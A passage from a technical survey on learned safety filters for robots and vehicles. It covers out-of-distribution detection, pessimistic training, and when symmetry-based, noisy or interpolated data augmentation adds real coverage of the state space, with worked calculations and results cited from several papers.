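The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed OOD states. If random numbers replaced the networks' disagreement as the score, 90 per cent of familiar trajectories would still pass after calibration, but so would 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A detector's ability to catch unfamiliar steps depends entirely on the score, and nobody can calibrate that ability without examples of what it should catch.

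Even the limit on false alarms holds only for trajectories from the source that produced the recordings, but adding a filter or a new controller changes which states the system visits. Seo and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as covering only one component of the filter. They also point out that the world model can be wrong about a step that the detector correctly accepts as familiar.

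### Detection adds no coverage

Suppose a share $c$ of the states that a system visits is familiar. A detector that catches a share $r$ of unfamiliar states and wrongly flags a share $a$ of familiar ones will intervene in a share

$$(1-c)\,r+c\,a$$

of all visited states. If half the visited states are unfamiliar, a perfect detector, with $r=1$ and $a=0$, intervenes in half of them. A realistic one with 5 per cent false alarms and no misses intervenes in 52.5 per cent. Engineers can lower that figure only by accepting more missed states, by keeping the system to familiar tasks or by extending the data. A better detector can't lower it below half without missing something.

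A filter that steers the system away from unfamiliar states early overrides the controller at the boundary of the familiar region. The system then visits fewer unfamiliar states, but a controller whose task lies beyond the boundary will keep outputting actions that would cross it. In the simulated block task, UNISafe lengthened the average run from 61 steps to 96.

The familiar region also gets narrower as the number of dimensions grows. Where it consists of thin tubes around demonstrations, only actions close to the expert's keep the system inside. In the extreme case, the filter lets the controller do little except copy the demonstrations.

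Seo and colleagues measured how the value of detection depends on the data. They again used the car with the round obstacle and varied the number of random trajectories added to the 1,000 expert ones. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Random trajectories | Known failures only | With OOD failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
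| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no recorded failures, the known-failures filter did no better than guessing, and treating OOD states as failures made a large difference. Ten random trajectories with a detector came close to the results from 500, which matters when each extra recording may end in a crash. But no row with a detector and few recordings matches the last two rows, where the detector made no difference. This car's state has only three dimensions, and with 15, engineers are unlikely to collect enough data by driving at random to match those two rows.

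### Explicit detection or pessimistic training?

Seo and colleagues tested pessimistic training on the simulated block task, and it did badly. They adapted CQL and COMBO, a related method that adds imagined data, to learn a safety value. With CQL, 33 per cent of runs failed, and with COMBO 41 per cent did, the same as without any filter. With the known-failures filter, which used neither pessimism nor detection, 30 per cent of runs failed.

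They offer a plausible reason. CQL and COMBO were built to rank actions by reward, so it doesn't matter if all the values are too low. A safety filter depends on where the value crosses zero, and lowering all the values moves that point. The researchers tried to correct for this by using calibration data to choose a new cut-off.

The comparison is informative about those two methods but is not quite a fair test of pessimism in general. Seo and colleagues adapted both as baselines for their own method and report one version of each. The CQL filter also learned without imagined runs, so it lacked the world model's predictions as well as the detector. Their explanation that pessimism made filtering too conservative fits only COMBO, which overrode 55 per cent of actions. CQL overrode 2 per cent, so its problem was intervening too little.

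Conservative CBFs are a better test of the idea because their safe and unsafe labels fix the zero level. They did well in Tabbara and Sibai's experiments, but those experiments were easier. Their camera task has a four-dimensional latent state, compared with 1,536 dimensions for the block task, and involves no contact between objects. None of these papers compares UNISafe with a conservative CBF on the same task and data, so the difference in results could come from the tasks.

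The controller itself can also be made pessimistic. Tao and colleagues generate unfamiliar state-action pairs and train the policy's value estimates to overstate cost and understate reward on them. Seo and colleagues tried the simpler approach of subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Their controller failed in 63 per cent of runs on the standard blocks and 95 per cent on the varied ones. Adding UNISafe as a filter lowered the rates to 26 and 36 per cent, though a third and a quarter of the runs, respectively, remained unfinished. A large enough reward can always outweigh such a penalty, whereas a filter with a threshold applies regardless of the reward.

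The evidence favours explicit detection for tasks that resemble the block experiments. Explicit detection also gives the system a signal to halt when a state is unfamiliar. A pessimistic predictor doesn't provide this signal, because a low score could mean either danger or missing data. Pessimistic training is simpler to run and needs no OOD threshold, and it may be enough when the state is small and the labels are good. A filter could use both methods. There is little evidence that either handles sudden faults; UNISafe assumes that the system starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

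## When does data augmentation add real coverage?

*Data augmentation* extends a dataset without new recordings by adding transformed, perturbed or generated copies of existing data. For example, if a recording shows two vehicles passing each other in the north of the field, engineers can add a copy in which the vehicles pass in the south. The copy increases coverage if it fills a gap in the data, but it adds evidence only if someone knows its correct label.

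### What makes a copy's label reliable

A safe label depends on what can happen later, so a transformation has to preserve more than the present distances. Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $u$ in state $x$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the present margin to failure. Suppose a transformation $T$ of the states comes with a matching change of each available action $u$ into another available action $\tilde u$, and every available action has such a match. Then $Tx$ has the same correct label as $x$ if, for every state and action,

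$$f(Tx,\tilde u)=T f(x,u) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(Tx)=\ell(x).$$

If the dynamics and the safety rule are both *invariant* under a transformation $T$, then any series of actions that keeps the system safe when it starts at $x$ has a matching series that keeps it safe when it starts at $Tx$, with the same margin at every step.

Shifting or rotating the whole scene meets both conditions for vehicles on an empty, flat, windless field. Mirroring it, with left and right steering swapped, also meets them if every vehicle turns equally sharply both ways. A steady crosswind breaks the condition on the dynamics for rotations, because the wind hits a rotated vehicle from a different side. A forbidden zone breaks the condition on the rule for shifts, because shifting a safe recording may move a vehicle into the zone and make the copy unsafe.

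*Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2024) uses a weaker condition. An augmentation is "dynamics-invariant" if it turns every possible transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) into another possible transition with the correct reward. The reward may change, as long as the new value can be computed. But Corrado and Hanna note that augmented transitions may not be as frequent in the data as they would be under the real dynamics. Copying a skid from wet ground to dry ground may give a possible transition, but a model trained on many such copies would overestimate how often vehicles skid on dry ground.

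The weaker condition is enough for a label that depends only on the present. If engineers move one of two vehicles to a random spot, they can recompute the distance between the vehicles, but they can't tell from it whether the vehicles still have time to avoid each other.

Even symmetries that look obvious need checking. Corrado and Hanna had to edit several standard simulated robots before mirror-image copies of the data were valid. One walking robot had a friction setting of 1.9 for its left foot and 0.9 for its right, which they believe was a typo.

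### How much data an exact symmetry saves

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how much invariance reduces the data needed by one family of methods. They consider a *group* of transformations, a set in which combining any two members or undoing any one gives a member of the set. The target function has the same value at every transformed version of a state, and the learner has $n$ noisy measurements of the function. It uses kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of smooth functions centred on the data points and penalises large or rapidly varying fits.

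Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $s$ measures the smoothness of the target. $M$ is the space of states and $G$ is the group. The *quotient space* $M/G$ is what remains of $M$ if all transformed versions of a state count as one, and $d$ is its dimension. Without any symmetry, the formula has the same dependence on $n$ as the minimax rate given earlier. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

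A finite symmetry group, such as reflection and the identity, leaves $d$ unchanged and divides the volume by at most the number of transformations in the group, so each measurement is worth at most that many. A continuous group, such as all rotations, can lower $d$ by up to the group's own dimension. A lower $d$ makes the error fall faster as data accumulate, while a finite group can reduce the error but doesn't change the rate at which it falls.

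The theorem requires both the space and the group to be *compact*, which roughly means that they have finite extent and include their own limits. Rotations meet this condition, but shifts across an unlimited plane don't. Shifts on a bounded field don't form a group, because a large enough shift pushes a vehicle over the edge. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give an example with $m$ points in three-dimensional space, where they avoid the problem by letting the space wrap around at its edges, and they count a reduction from $3m$ dimensions to $3m-6$. But a space that wraps around isn't symmetric under arbitrary rotations, so the example is better read as a count of dimensions than as an application of the theorem.

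They argue that the result is relevant to neural networks because some behave like kernel methods in certain regimes. The result doesn't prove that an ordinary safety predictor would gain as much.

### The saving for two and five vehicles

For vehicles, the reduction in dimension doesn't depend on the theorem. As shown earlier, describing the second vehicle relative to the first cuts the state of two vehicles from 6 numbers to 3. In a group of any size, describing all the others relative to the first removes the same three numbers (the shared position and heading), so five vehicles need 12 numbers instead of 15. By the rate above with $s=1$, halving the squared error then takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 16 times for two vehicles, and 128 times instead of 362 times for five.

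If the vehicles are identical, renumbering them also leaves the label unchanged. Five vehicles have $5!=120$ orderings, so renumbering turns each recorded state into at most 120 labeled states. If one of the vehicles is a truck that turns more slowly, only the other four are interchangeable, and the maximum falls to $4!=24$.

A short calculation converts such factors into dimensions. With ten bins per axis and far more cells than data points, $N$ states cover a share of about $N/10^d$. If each state has $K$ label-preserving copies, all in different cells, the share becomes

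$$\frac{NK}{10^d}=\frac{N}{10^{\,d-\log_{10}K}}.$$

The copies therefore offset at most $\log_{10}K$ dimensions. Adding a mirror image of every state offsets 0.3 of a dimension, and offsetting one whole dimension takes ten copies of every state.

| Vehicles | Numbers in the state | Relative numbers | Orderings | Dimensions the orderings pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0.8 |
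| 5 | 15 | 12 | 120 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 27 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |

With finer bins, the same copies offset fewer dimensions. At 20 bins per axis, the 120 orderings offset only 1.6 dimensions. By the error formula with $s=1$ and $d=12$, 120 times as much data would cut the squared error roughly in half.

Symmetry is enough to solve the coverage problem for two vehicles. Their relative states fit in the 6,300 cells counted earlier, so 10,000 evenly spread states would cover about 80 per cent of the cells. Adding mirrored copies of each state and copies with the vehicles swapped raises coverage to 99.8 per cent. Coverage in the original six dimensions was 1 per cent.

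Augmentation still cannot provide good coverage for five vehicles. Relative positions span a wider range than positions on the field, so ten bins per axis would be coarser than before. With cells of the original size, there are at least $2.5\times10^{13}$ relative arrangements, at most 40 times fewer than the original $10^{15}$ cells. The reduction is less than a factor of 1,000 because vehicles spread across the whole field can't be shifted far without leaving it. Even with all 120 orderings and their mirror images, 10,000 recorded states would cover at most about one arrangement in ten million.

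### How many copies are enough?

Making every possible copy quickly becomes impractical. Ten vehicles have 3.6 million orderings, and there are infinitely many rotations. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) prove in *Data Augmentation* that a random selection of transformations can give the full statistical benefit.

Their result concerns models that are weighted sums of $r$ fixed functions, such as polynomials with $r$ coefficients. Let $r_{\text{inv}}$ be the number of coefficients that remain free if the model has to be invariant. With $n$ data points and a random set $S$ of $|S|$ transformations, the expected squared error, compared with the best invariant model, is at most of order

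$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n}+\frac{r}{n|S|}.$$

Averaging over the whole group would remove every part of the fitted function that changes under the transformations. Averaging over a random set $S$ of transformations instead shrinks the squared size of those parts by a factor of $|S|$, just as averaging shrinks independent noise. Once $|S|$ reaches about $r/r_{\text{inv}}$, the error from those parts is no larger than the error that would remain with full augmentation, and more copies help little.

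A quadratic polynomial in the 15 numbers that describe five vehicles has 136 coefficients, but only 16 are free if renumbering the vehicles must not change the output. The ratio of 136 to 16 is 8.5, so augmenting the data with about nine random orderings of the vehicles does nearly as much as using all 120. For ten vehicles the ratio is 31, and 31 random orderings can replace all 3.6 million.

The same ratio is the factor by which invariance can reduce the error, so a model that gains more from a symmetry needs more copies. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's counting theorem implies that, for a finite group, $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ approaches the size of the group as the model becomes more flexible. A very flexible model of five vehicles could therefore reduce its error by up to a factor of 120, but it would need roughly 120 orderings of the vehicles. For rotations, the ratio has no upper limit.

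A single random set can also serve many learning tasks at once if it is larger by a logarithmic factor. Exact invariance is harder to achieve. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if a model can represent every way a function can vary under a finite group, ordinary averaging over anything less than the whole group leaves some outputs that change. A safety filter's verdict on a borderline arrangement of vehicles could therefore depend on how the vehicles are numbered.

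These guarantees extend to safe-or-unsafe labels, but they limit the average error, not the error at any particular state. They also assume that the transformations leave the distribution of recorded states unchanged. Rotations would violate this assumption for Yang and Sibai's car demonstrations, which all start from the same corner.

### Copies or built-in invariance?

Relative coordinates build the invariance into the model's input, so shifting or rotating the scene can't change the model's output. Augmentation instead encourages the model to learn the invariance from examples. It is easier to add to an existing training process, but it may use the symmetry less fully.

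*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives an example in which augmentation needs more data than applying a symmetry directly to new states. Suppose states are the whole numbers from $-2k$ to $2k$, excluding zero, and changing a state's sign never changes the correct label of any state that occurs in use. The learner may choose only rules that mark exactly $k$ of the positive states as unsafe and every negative state as safe. If it applies the symmetry to a new positive state, it can conclude without any data that the state is safe, because its negative is. Augmentation applies the symmetry only to recorded states, and the learner must still choose one of the allowed rules. That rule may wrongly mark unrecorded states as unsafe, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $k$.

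The experimental evidence is mixed. Adly (2026, *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*) trained small networks on points in a ring whose labels alternate between $n$ equal petals, so that rotating the ring by one $n$th of a full circle leaves the labels unchanged. A network that averages its output over the $n$ rotations reached 80 per cent accuracy at dataset sizes where a network trained on augmented data did not. When the augmented network also averaged over rotations at test time, the two matched exactly.

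That match is expected because both networks then perform the same calculation. The augmented network's earlier failure is also weak evidence about ordinary augmentation. Adly trained it to make the *average* of its $n$ outputs correct, which does not directly penalise errors in individual outputs, whereas ordinary augmentation penalises an error on each copy.

Adly also tested whether the saving grows in proportion to $n$. If the saving grows as $n^\beta$, the theory predicts $\beta=1$. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a replication with more closely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

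On QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that a model with built-in symmetry improved faster with more data than the same model with augmentation, but augmentation was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. Earlier experiments described in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) also disagree. Quiroga and colleagues found no advantage for built-in symmetry in image classification, while Gerken and colleagues found a large one in labeling the parts of spherical images.

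For the vehicles, relative coordinates are the better choice for shifts and rotations because they are exact and need no copies. Sorting the vehicles by distance from the first one removes most of the duplication caused by different orderings, but the input then jumps whenever two vehicles change places in the list. Random reordering during training avoids the jumps, but the model then learns the invariance only approximately.

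### Which copies help a policy learn?

Corrado and Hanna tested what makes augmentation useful in *reinforcement learning*, where a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. In four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to push, slide, lift or turn an object and was rewarded only for reaching the goal. They made copies of the data by replacing the goal with a random one and recomputing the reward. These copies are valid because the goal doesn't affect the physics. In a fifth task, a point had to reach a goal on a flat surface, and they made copies by moving the point to a random position or rotating the scene.

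One study compared augmented copies of existing data with an equal amount of extra data collected by the policy. On the point task, the copies were much better. Doubling the data by moving the point was nearly as good as collecting eight times as much. On the pushing task, copies halved the number of interactions needed. Across the arm tasks, however, extra real data generally worked as well or better.

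Copies with new goals cover new state-action combinations and also contain more successes. To separate the two effects, Corrado and Hanna made copies that never contained a success. In the sliding, lifting and turning tasks, these worked as well as ordinary copies, so added coverage explains the benefit there. In the pushing and point tasks, they helped less than ordinary copies but more than no copies. The comparison slightly favours the copies without successes, because the researchers report the best of three mixing ratios for those copies.

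In the pushing task, learning was fastest when 5 per cent of the augmented copies contained a success, and the highest shares slowed it. Coverage also helped policies reach new goals. When the researchers trained the arm on goals from a quarter of the usual area and tested it on the whole area, copies without successes accounted for most of the improvement.

The number of copies also mattered, even when each training update used the same mix of two copies for every real transition. On the lifting task, the policy learned nothing when Corrado and Hanna generated two new copies per update, and succeeded every time when they generated 16. Generating more copies gives the policy more variety, so it trains on the same ones less often. Raising the share of copies in each update helped less reliably and made the sliding task harder to learn.

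These experiments are good evidence that valid copies can add useful coverage, but they measure task success rather than safety. The policies also kept collecting real data, so they could discover and correct their mistakes, which a safety predictor trained on a fixed dataset can't do.

### Choosing copies by hand

Corrado, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied the fixed-dataset case. They argue that random copies often show poor behaviour even when the physics is right. If a recording shows a car pulling into a parking space, most random shifts and rotations show the car driving somewhere useless. In their method, a person writes rules that keep only copies that make progress. For parking, the rule moves and turns each recording so the car ends up inside a space.

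The researchers started with one to ten recorded trajectories per task and generated a million transitions with each method of augmentation. The tasks were mazes for a point and for a four-legged robot, parking, and robot football. Guided copies almost always gave the best results. In the four-legged robot's medium-sized maze, they scored three times as high as the next best method with all three learning algorithms. Random copies gave worse results than no augmentation with all three algorithms in the four-legged robot's smallest maze, and with two of the three in the parking task.

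The researchers then gave a physical robot a single recording in which it fumbled the ball and took an indirect route to the goal. The table shows how many of ten attempts ended in a goal.

| Data | Easy start | Hard start |
|---|---|---|
| Guided copies | 8 | 7 |
| Random copies | 4 | 0 |
| Copies from a learned dynamics model | 0 | 0 |
| Recording only | 4 | 0 |
| Controller that made the recording | 9 | 2 |

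With ten attempts each, the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 7 and 0 is hard to explain that way. The learned dynamics model probably failed because one trajectory contains too little data to fit it, whereas shifts and rotations require no fitting.

A person has to write new rules for every task, and Corrado and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where progress is hard to judge, as in chess. Rules that help a policy could be wrong for a safety filter, because the filter must also judge bad actions, such as driving away from the parking space. The valid copies that the rules discard may be among the most useful for a filter.

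A million copies of one recording also can't cover the football robot's whole state space, which has five dimensions, three for the robot's position and heading and two for the ball's position. The recording is a one-dimensional curve, and shifts and rotations add three dimensions, so the copies lie in a set of at most four. Mirroring adds a second such set but no further dimension. If the ball never rolled behind the robot in the recording, it doesn't do so in any of the copies.

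## When does augmentation add little or do harm, and what can only new data supply?

An exact symmetry guarantees that a transformed copy of a recorded state has the same correct label as the original. Engineers often have no symmetry that produces states in the gaps in their data, so they add random noise to recorded states, interpolate between recordings or train a model to generate new ones. These methods add no observations of what happens in new states. Each relies on an assumption about those states, which can be wrong where the data are thin.

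### How far noisy copies reach

The joint state of two race cars has ten numbers, five for each car (position, heading, speed and turn rate). With ten bins per axis, 10,000 recorded states cover at most one cell in a million. If engineers add 100 noisy copies of each state, the share rises to at most about one in 10,000, because each copy can fill at most one new cell. Covering 1 per cent of the cells would take 10,000 copies of every state, each in a cell of its own.

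Small noise doesn't get that far. If the coverage distance is $\epsilon$ and no copy is more than $\delta$ from its original, every state that the copies cover is within $\epsilon+\delta$ of a recorded state. The copies can therefore multiply the covered volume by at most

$$\left(1+\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^d.$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\epsilon$ and the state has ten numbers, that factor is 2.6, however many copies the engineers make.

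They could cover at least the same share without copies by raising the coverage distance from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+\delta$. Adding copies and raising the distance both assume that the correct label stays the same a little farther from each recorded state. If it does, the copies are useful training examples, but if it doesn't, the larger share overstates what the data covers.

### Interpolated and generated states

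*Mixup* makes a new example by moving part of the way from one recorded example to another. It can cover much more of the state space than adding noise, because 10,000 states form about 50 million pairs. When a state has ten numbers, each split into ten bins, the line between two random states passes through about 34 cells on average, so together the lines could reach at most 17 per cent of the cells. With 15 numbers, the limit falls to about 2.5 cells in a million.

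Mixup can label unsafe states as safe, because the line between two safe states can pass through an obstacle. Suppose the point robot's data contains two safe states on opposite sides of a round obstacle of radius 1, each 1.2 from its centre. The midpoint between them is the centre of the obstacle, and Mixup would label it safe.

Interpolated motion has a similar problem. If $M$ bounds the curvature of the next state as a function of the current state and action, then the interpolated next state halfway between two examples a distance $D$ apart can be wrong by up to $MD^2/8$. Halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) ran interpolated states and actions for a simulated walking robot through the simulator and compared the true outcomes with the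 interpolated ones. Interpolating between random pairs gave larger errors than interpolating between nearest neighbours.

A learned generator can produce states anywhere, but it is trained on the same recordings, so anything else it contributes comes from its designers' assumptions. Gao and colleagues' results for the simulated half-cheetah suggest how this goes wrong when data are scarce. They tested MOBILE, which learns a dynamics model, and IQL, which doesn't. On the usual scale, 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. With about a million recorded steps, MOBILE scored 74.5 and IQL 47.1. With about 40,000, MOBILE scored −3.2 and IQL 40.9. The learned model is a plausible cause of MOBILE's drop, although one method without a dynamics model also fell steeply, from 61.3 to 9.9.

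A physics simulator is a better source of generated data because its equations add information that the recordings lack, but it can still model the real machine inaccurately.

### Labels that cross the safety boundary

Adding noise does the most damage near the safety limit, where a predictor most needs to be right. Suppose two vehicles are 60 centimetres apart, the minimum allowed distance is 50, and engineers add noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to every position coordinate. The vehicles will be too close in about one copy in five. If every copy keeps the original label "safe", 100 copies of this state add about 20 false labels. A single recorded violation nearby would then have little influence on the predictor.

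Recomputing the distance would correct those 20 labels, but not the labels of copies in which the vehicles have no time to avoid each other even though they obey the rule now. Using less noise near the boundary reduces the errors, but it also adds less coverage there and requires knowing roughly where the boundary is.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm augmentation does. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) cites evidence from earlier work that augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes while raising it on others. In a safety model the classes are safe and unsafe states, which are rarely equally common. Suppose 95 per cent of test states are safe, and augmentation raises accuracy on safe states from 96 to 99 per cent but lowers it on unsafe states from 90 to 75 per cent. Overall accuracy then rises from 95.7 to 97.8 per cent, while the share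 of unsafe states misclassified as safe rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

### When a symmetry holds only approximately

Walls around a ten-metre square field break the vehicles' rotation symmetry. A car 3.3 metres east and 3.3 metres north of the centre, heading north-east, has room to turn before it reaches a wall. Rotating the car's position and heading 45 degrees clockwise about the centre puts it about 30 centimetres from the east wall, pointing straight at it. If its tightest turn has a radius of 80 centimetres, it can't avoid the wall, but the augmented copy keeps the label "safe".

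A square field has eight exact symmetries, which are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with or without a reflection. Augmenting with them multiplies the data by at most eight. At ten bins per axis, each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells to cover by ten, so the augmentation offsets at most about 0.9 of a dimension.

Approximate symmetries can still be worth using. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) work out the trade-off in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of a function $f$ over all transformed versions $gx$ of a state $x$. If the transformations leave the distribution of states unchanged, averaging keeps the mean of $f$ and reduces its variance:

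$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\bigr].$$

The last term is how much $f$ varies among the transformed versions of one state, and averaging removes it. If the symmetry is only approximate, averaging still reduces variance but also shifts the mean. Chen and colleagues relate this bias to the *Wasserstein distance* between the original and transformed data, which is the smallest average distance states must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the slope of $f$ is at most $L$, the mean shifts by at most $L$ times that distance, averaged over the transformations.

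More data reduces the variance of an estimate but not the bias from an approximate symmetry, so augmenting with that symmetry can help when the dataset is small and do harm when it is large. For example, a drone passes a pylon in a steady wind, which pushes it towards the pylon on the upwind side and makes its average clearance there 10 centimetres less than on the downwind side. Clearances on each side have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Engineers want to estimate the average clearance on the upwind side, and they can add mirrored recordings from the downwind side. The table gives the typical error of their estimate in centimetres.

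| Recorded passes on each side | Upwind passes only | With mirrored downwind passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

With more than eight passes on each side, the mirrored recordings make the estimate worse. The pooled average overstates the upwind clearance by 5 centimetres, which is dangerous. On the downwind side, the same error would only cause needless caution.

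Bouyahia and colleagues describe the trade-off using the *group diameter*, which is how far augmentation can move an input. They bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data, by the sum of three terms. These measure how much augmentation changes the data distribution, how much the trained model depends on individual training examples, and how sensitive the model is to the choice of augmentations. A larger diameter can reduce the dependence on individual examples, but it allows the other two terms to grow. They conclude that moderate augmentation works best and support the bound with experiments on small images of digits and clothing.

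For the walled field, the diameter depends on the largest rotation engineers allow. A car 4.7 metres from the centre moves 16 centimetres if they rotate the scene by 2 degrees and 9.4 metres if they rotate it by 180. The theory explains why some middle value may be best but doesn't supply that value for a given field. It also concerns average error, and even a 2-degree rotation can carry a car across the safety boundary if the car starts close enough.

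### Synthetic states can blind an OOD detector

A detector fitted to the augmented dataset will classify synthetic states as in-distribution. Adding 100 noisy copies of each state can enlarge the region that a nearest-neighbour detector accepts by up to about a hundredfold, although nobody has observed any outcomes in the added region.

In the point robot example, the predictor and the detector can then fail together. Interpolation puts a training example at the centre of the obstacle with the label "safe". The predictor learns that label, and the detector measures a distance of zero to the nearest training point, so a filter that relies on both would let the robot drive into the obstacle.

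Augmentation can also make ensemble disagreement unreliable. Networks trained only on the recordings might disagree about the obstacle's centre, but after training on the same synthetic label they will tend to agree. Their agreement then reflects the augmentation rule and is not evidence about the outcome. Bouyahia and colleagues cite work arguing that augmentation can make models misrepresent their uncertainty, but don't discuss detectors for safety filters.

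A simple precaution is to fit and calibrate the detector only on recorded states and copies of them made with a symmetry that engineers have checked. The predictor can still train on the noisier augmented data. Restricting the detector's data will cause more interventions, but the extra interventions will occur where no outcomes have been observed.

### The best case for augmentation

Gao and colleagues report the most favourable results for interpolation. Their method, *boundary-aware data augmentation* (BADA), finds a recorded state's nearest neighbour and moves the state a small part of the way towards it. The action, reward and next state move by the same fraction. One version searches only the steps just before and after the state in the same recording, while the other searches the whole dataset.

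Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the recordings for three simulated robots, about 100,000 steps per dataset, and trained a policy with and without the copies. Without copies, the scores over 12 datasets totalled 529.6. Copies from the whole-dataset version of BADA raised the total to 620.8. Mixup with random pairs lowered it to 383.4, and adding noise to the states left it almost unchanged at 525.4. Training on all the recordings gave 849.9, so BADA recovered about 28 per cent of the score lost by discarding nine-tenths of the data.

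How much it recovered depended on who made the recordings. Each score below is the sum for the three robots.

| Source of the recordings | A tenth of the data | The same with BADA copies | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 35.8 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Partly trained policy | 148.3 | 205.2 | 239.7 |
| Policies from successive stages of training | 43.3 | 68.3 | 241.7 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 302.2 | 306.0 | 312.3 |

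BADA recovered 62 per cent of the loss for the partly trained policy, whose recordings probably resemble one another, but only 13 per cent for recordings from successive stages of training. These recordings are the most varied, so a random tenth of them probably omits behaviour that interpolating between the remaining states cannot restore.

*Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026) takes another approach. Their tasks involve moving an object, such as a camera lens, to a precise position when the actuator distorts each movement in an unknown way. The recorded controller adjusts one coordinate at a time and reaches the target by a long zigzag. They add up the actions between two recorded states $s_i$ and $s_j$ to make one action, a *shortcut*, that should go straight from the first to the second. If the next state is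 $s+Wa$ for some fixed matrix $W$, then

$$s_i+W(a_i+a_{i+1}+\dots+a_{j-1})=s_j,$$

and the copy is exactly right. It contains no new state, but it adds an action that nobody tried from $s_i$.

With other distortions, the shortcut may not end at the recorded end point. Schmähling and colleagues prove that it still helps if the expected improvement is large compared with the possible placement error. In nearly all their simulated tasks, CQL found better policies when it trained with shortcuts. It failed with a distortion that rotates movements by different angles in different quadrants. Suppose the rotation is −0.3 radians in one quadrant and 0.6 in the next (the experiment's averages), and the controller takes one step of length 1 in each, commanding the same direction both times. A single step of length 2 from the start ends 0.87 away from the recorded end point, so the shortcut gives the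 wrong next state.

Gao and colleagues report reward, and Schmähling and colleagues report how close the object gets to its target. A policy can improve on both measures and still enter unsafe states as often as before, so neither paper is evidence about safety.

### Wider coverage or a smoother fit?

BADA probably works mainly by smoothing, because its copies are so close to recorded states that they can hardly change the covered share. Its formula moves each state a fraction of the way towards a neighbour. That fraction is no larger than the distance between them, and never more than 0.2. If the neighbour is 0.05 away, the state moves at most 5 per cent of that distance.

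Comparing the two versions of BADA supports this reading. One version interpolates between consecutive steps of a single recording, so the states it produces stay within the narrow region that the recording already covers. It scored 619.7, almost the same as the 620.8 of the version that searches the whole dataset. If the main benefit came from new coverage between recordings, the whole-dataset version should have scored clearly higher.

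Gao and colleagues trained a simulated kitchen robot with CQL and added noise to the recorded next state in a fifth of the steps. On one dataset, the noise lowered the score from 31.1 to 20.6 without BADA, but only from 35.5 to 34.6 with the version of BADA that interpolates within a recording. Averaging neighbouring steps dilutes errors in the data, which is useful even when coverage stays the same. Gao and colleagues also report that BADA adds little when the dataset already covers the task well.

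Smoothing doesn't protect much against larger disturbances. When Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the half-cheetah's observations, one method's score dropped from 90.8 to 42.2 without BADA and from 91.7 to 44.6 with it.

Chen and colleagues also treat adding noise as fundamentally different from applying a symmetry, because noise smooths a model but can't leave the data distribution exactly unchanged. A smoother safety predictor may be easier to certify, but it can also blur a real boundary. If its output should change from safe to unsafe over 5 centimetres, the predictor needs a steep slope there.

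Shortcuts do add policy-relative coverage, because they give the dataset actions that a better policy would take. For linear dynamics, the outcomes of these actions are correct. Shortcuts do not change the geometric coverage of the states.

### Measuring what an assumption can't supply

A measurement can reveal that the assumption behind a copied label is wrong, whereas the label itself can't because it follows from that assumption. If engineers drive a real car at the east wall from 30 centimetres away, they will find out that rotation isn't a symmetry of the walled field. Rotating or interpolating normal recordings also can't show how a car moves with a jammed wheel, so someone has to model the fault or induce it.

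Schmähling and colleagues use synthetic data only to guide the collection of new data. Their method, LIFT, uses shortcuts to train a component that suggests actions while the original controller is running. The system carries out the suggestions, and the dataset stores only what actually happened. In simulations with five position coordinates, they collected three datasets of 100 trajectories with each method. Policies trained on LIFT's data did best, although LIFT explored less than methods that deliberately tried unfamiliar actions. Wide exploration often left the original controller in states from which it recovered badly. Bad recoveries make the data worse for training a positioning policy, but they could be the examples needed to train a safety predictor.

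Noise is also more informative when applied to the real system than when added to recorded data. Disturbing the steering while an expert drives shows how the car moves, how the expert responds and what happens as a result, whereas shifting a recorded car 10 centimetres sideways in a file only creates a new state with an assumed label. The earlier half-cheetah results showed how effective such recordings of disturbed driving or movement can be against drift, provided that the dataset stores the action the expert intended.

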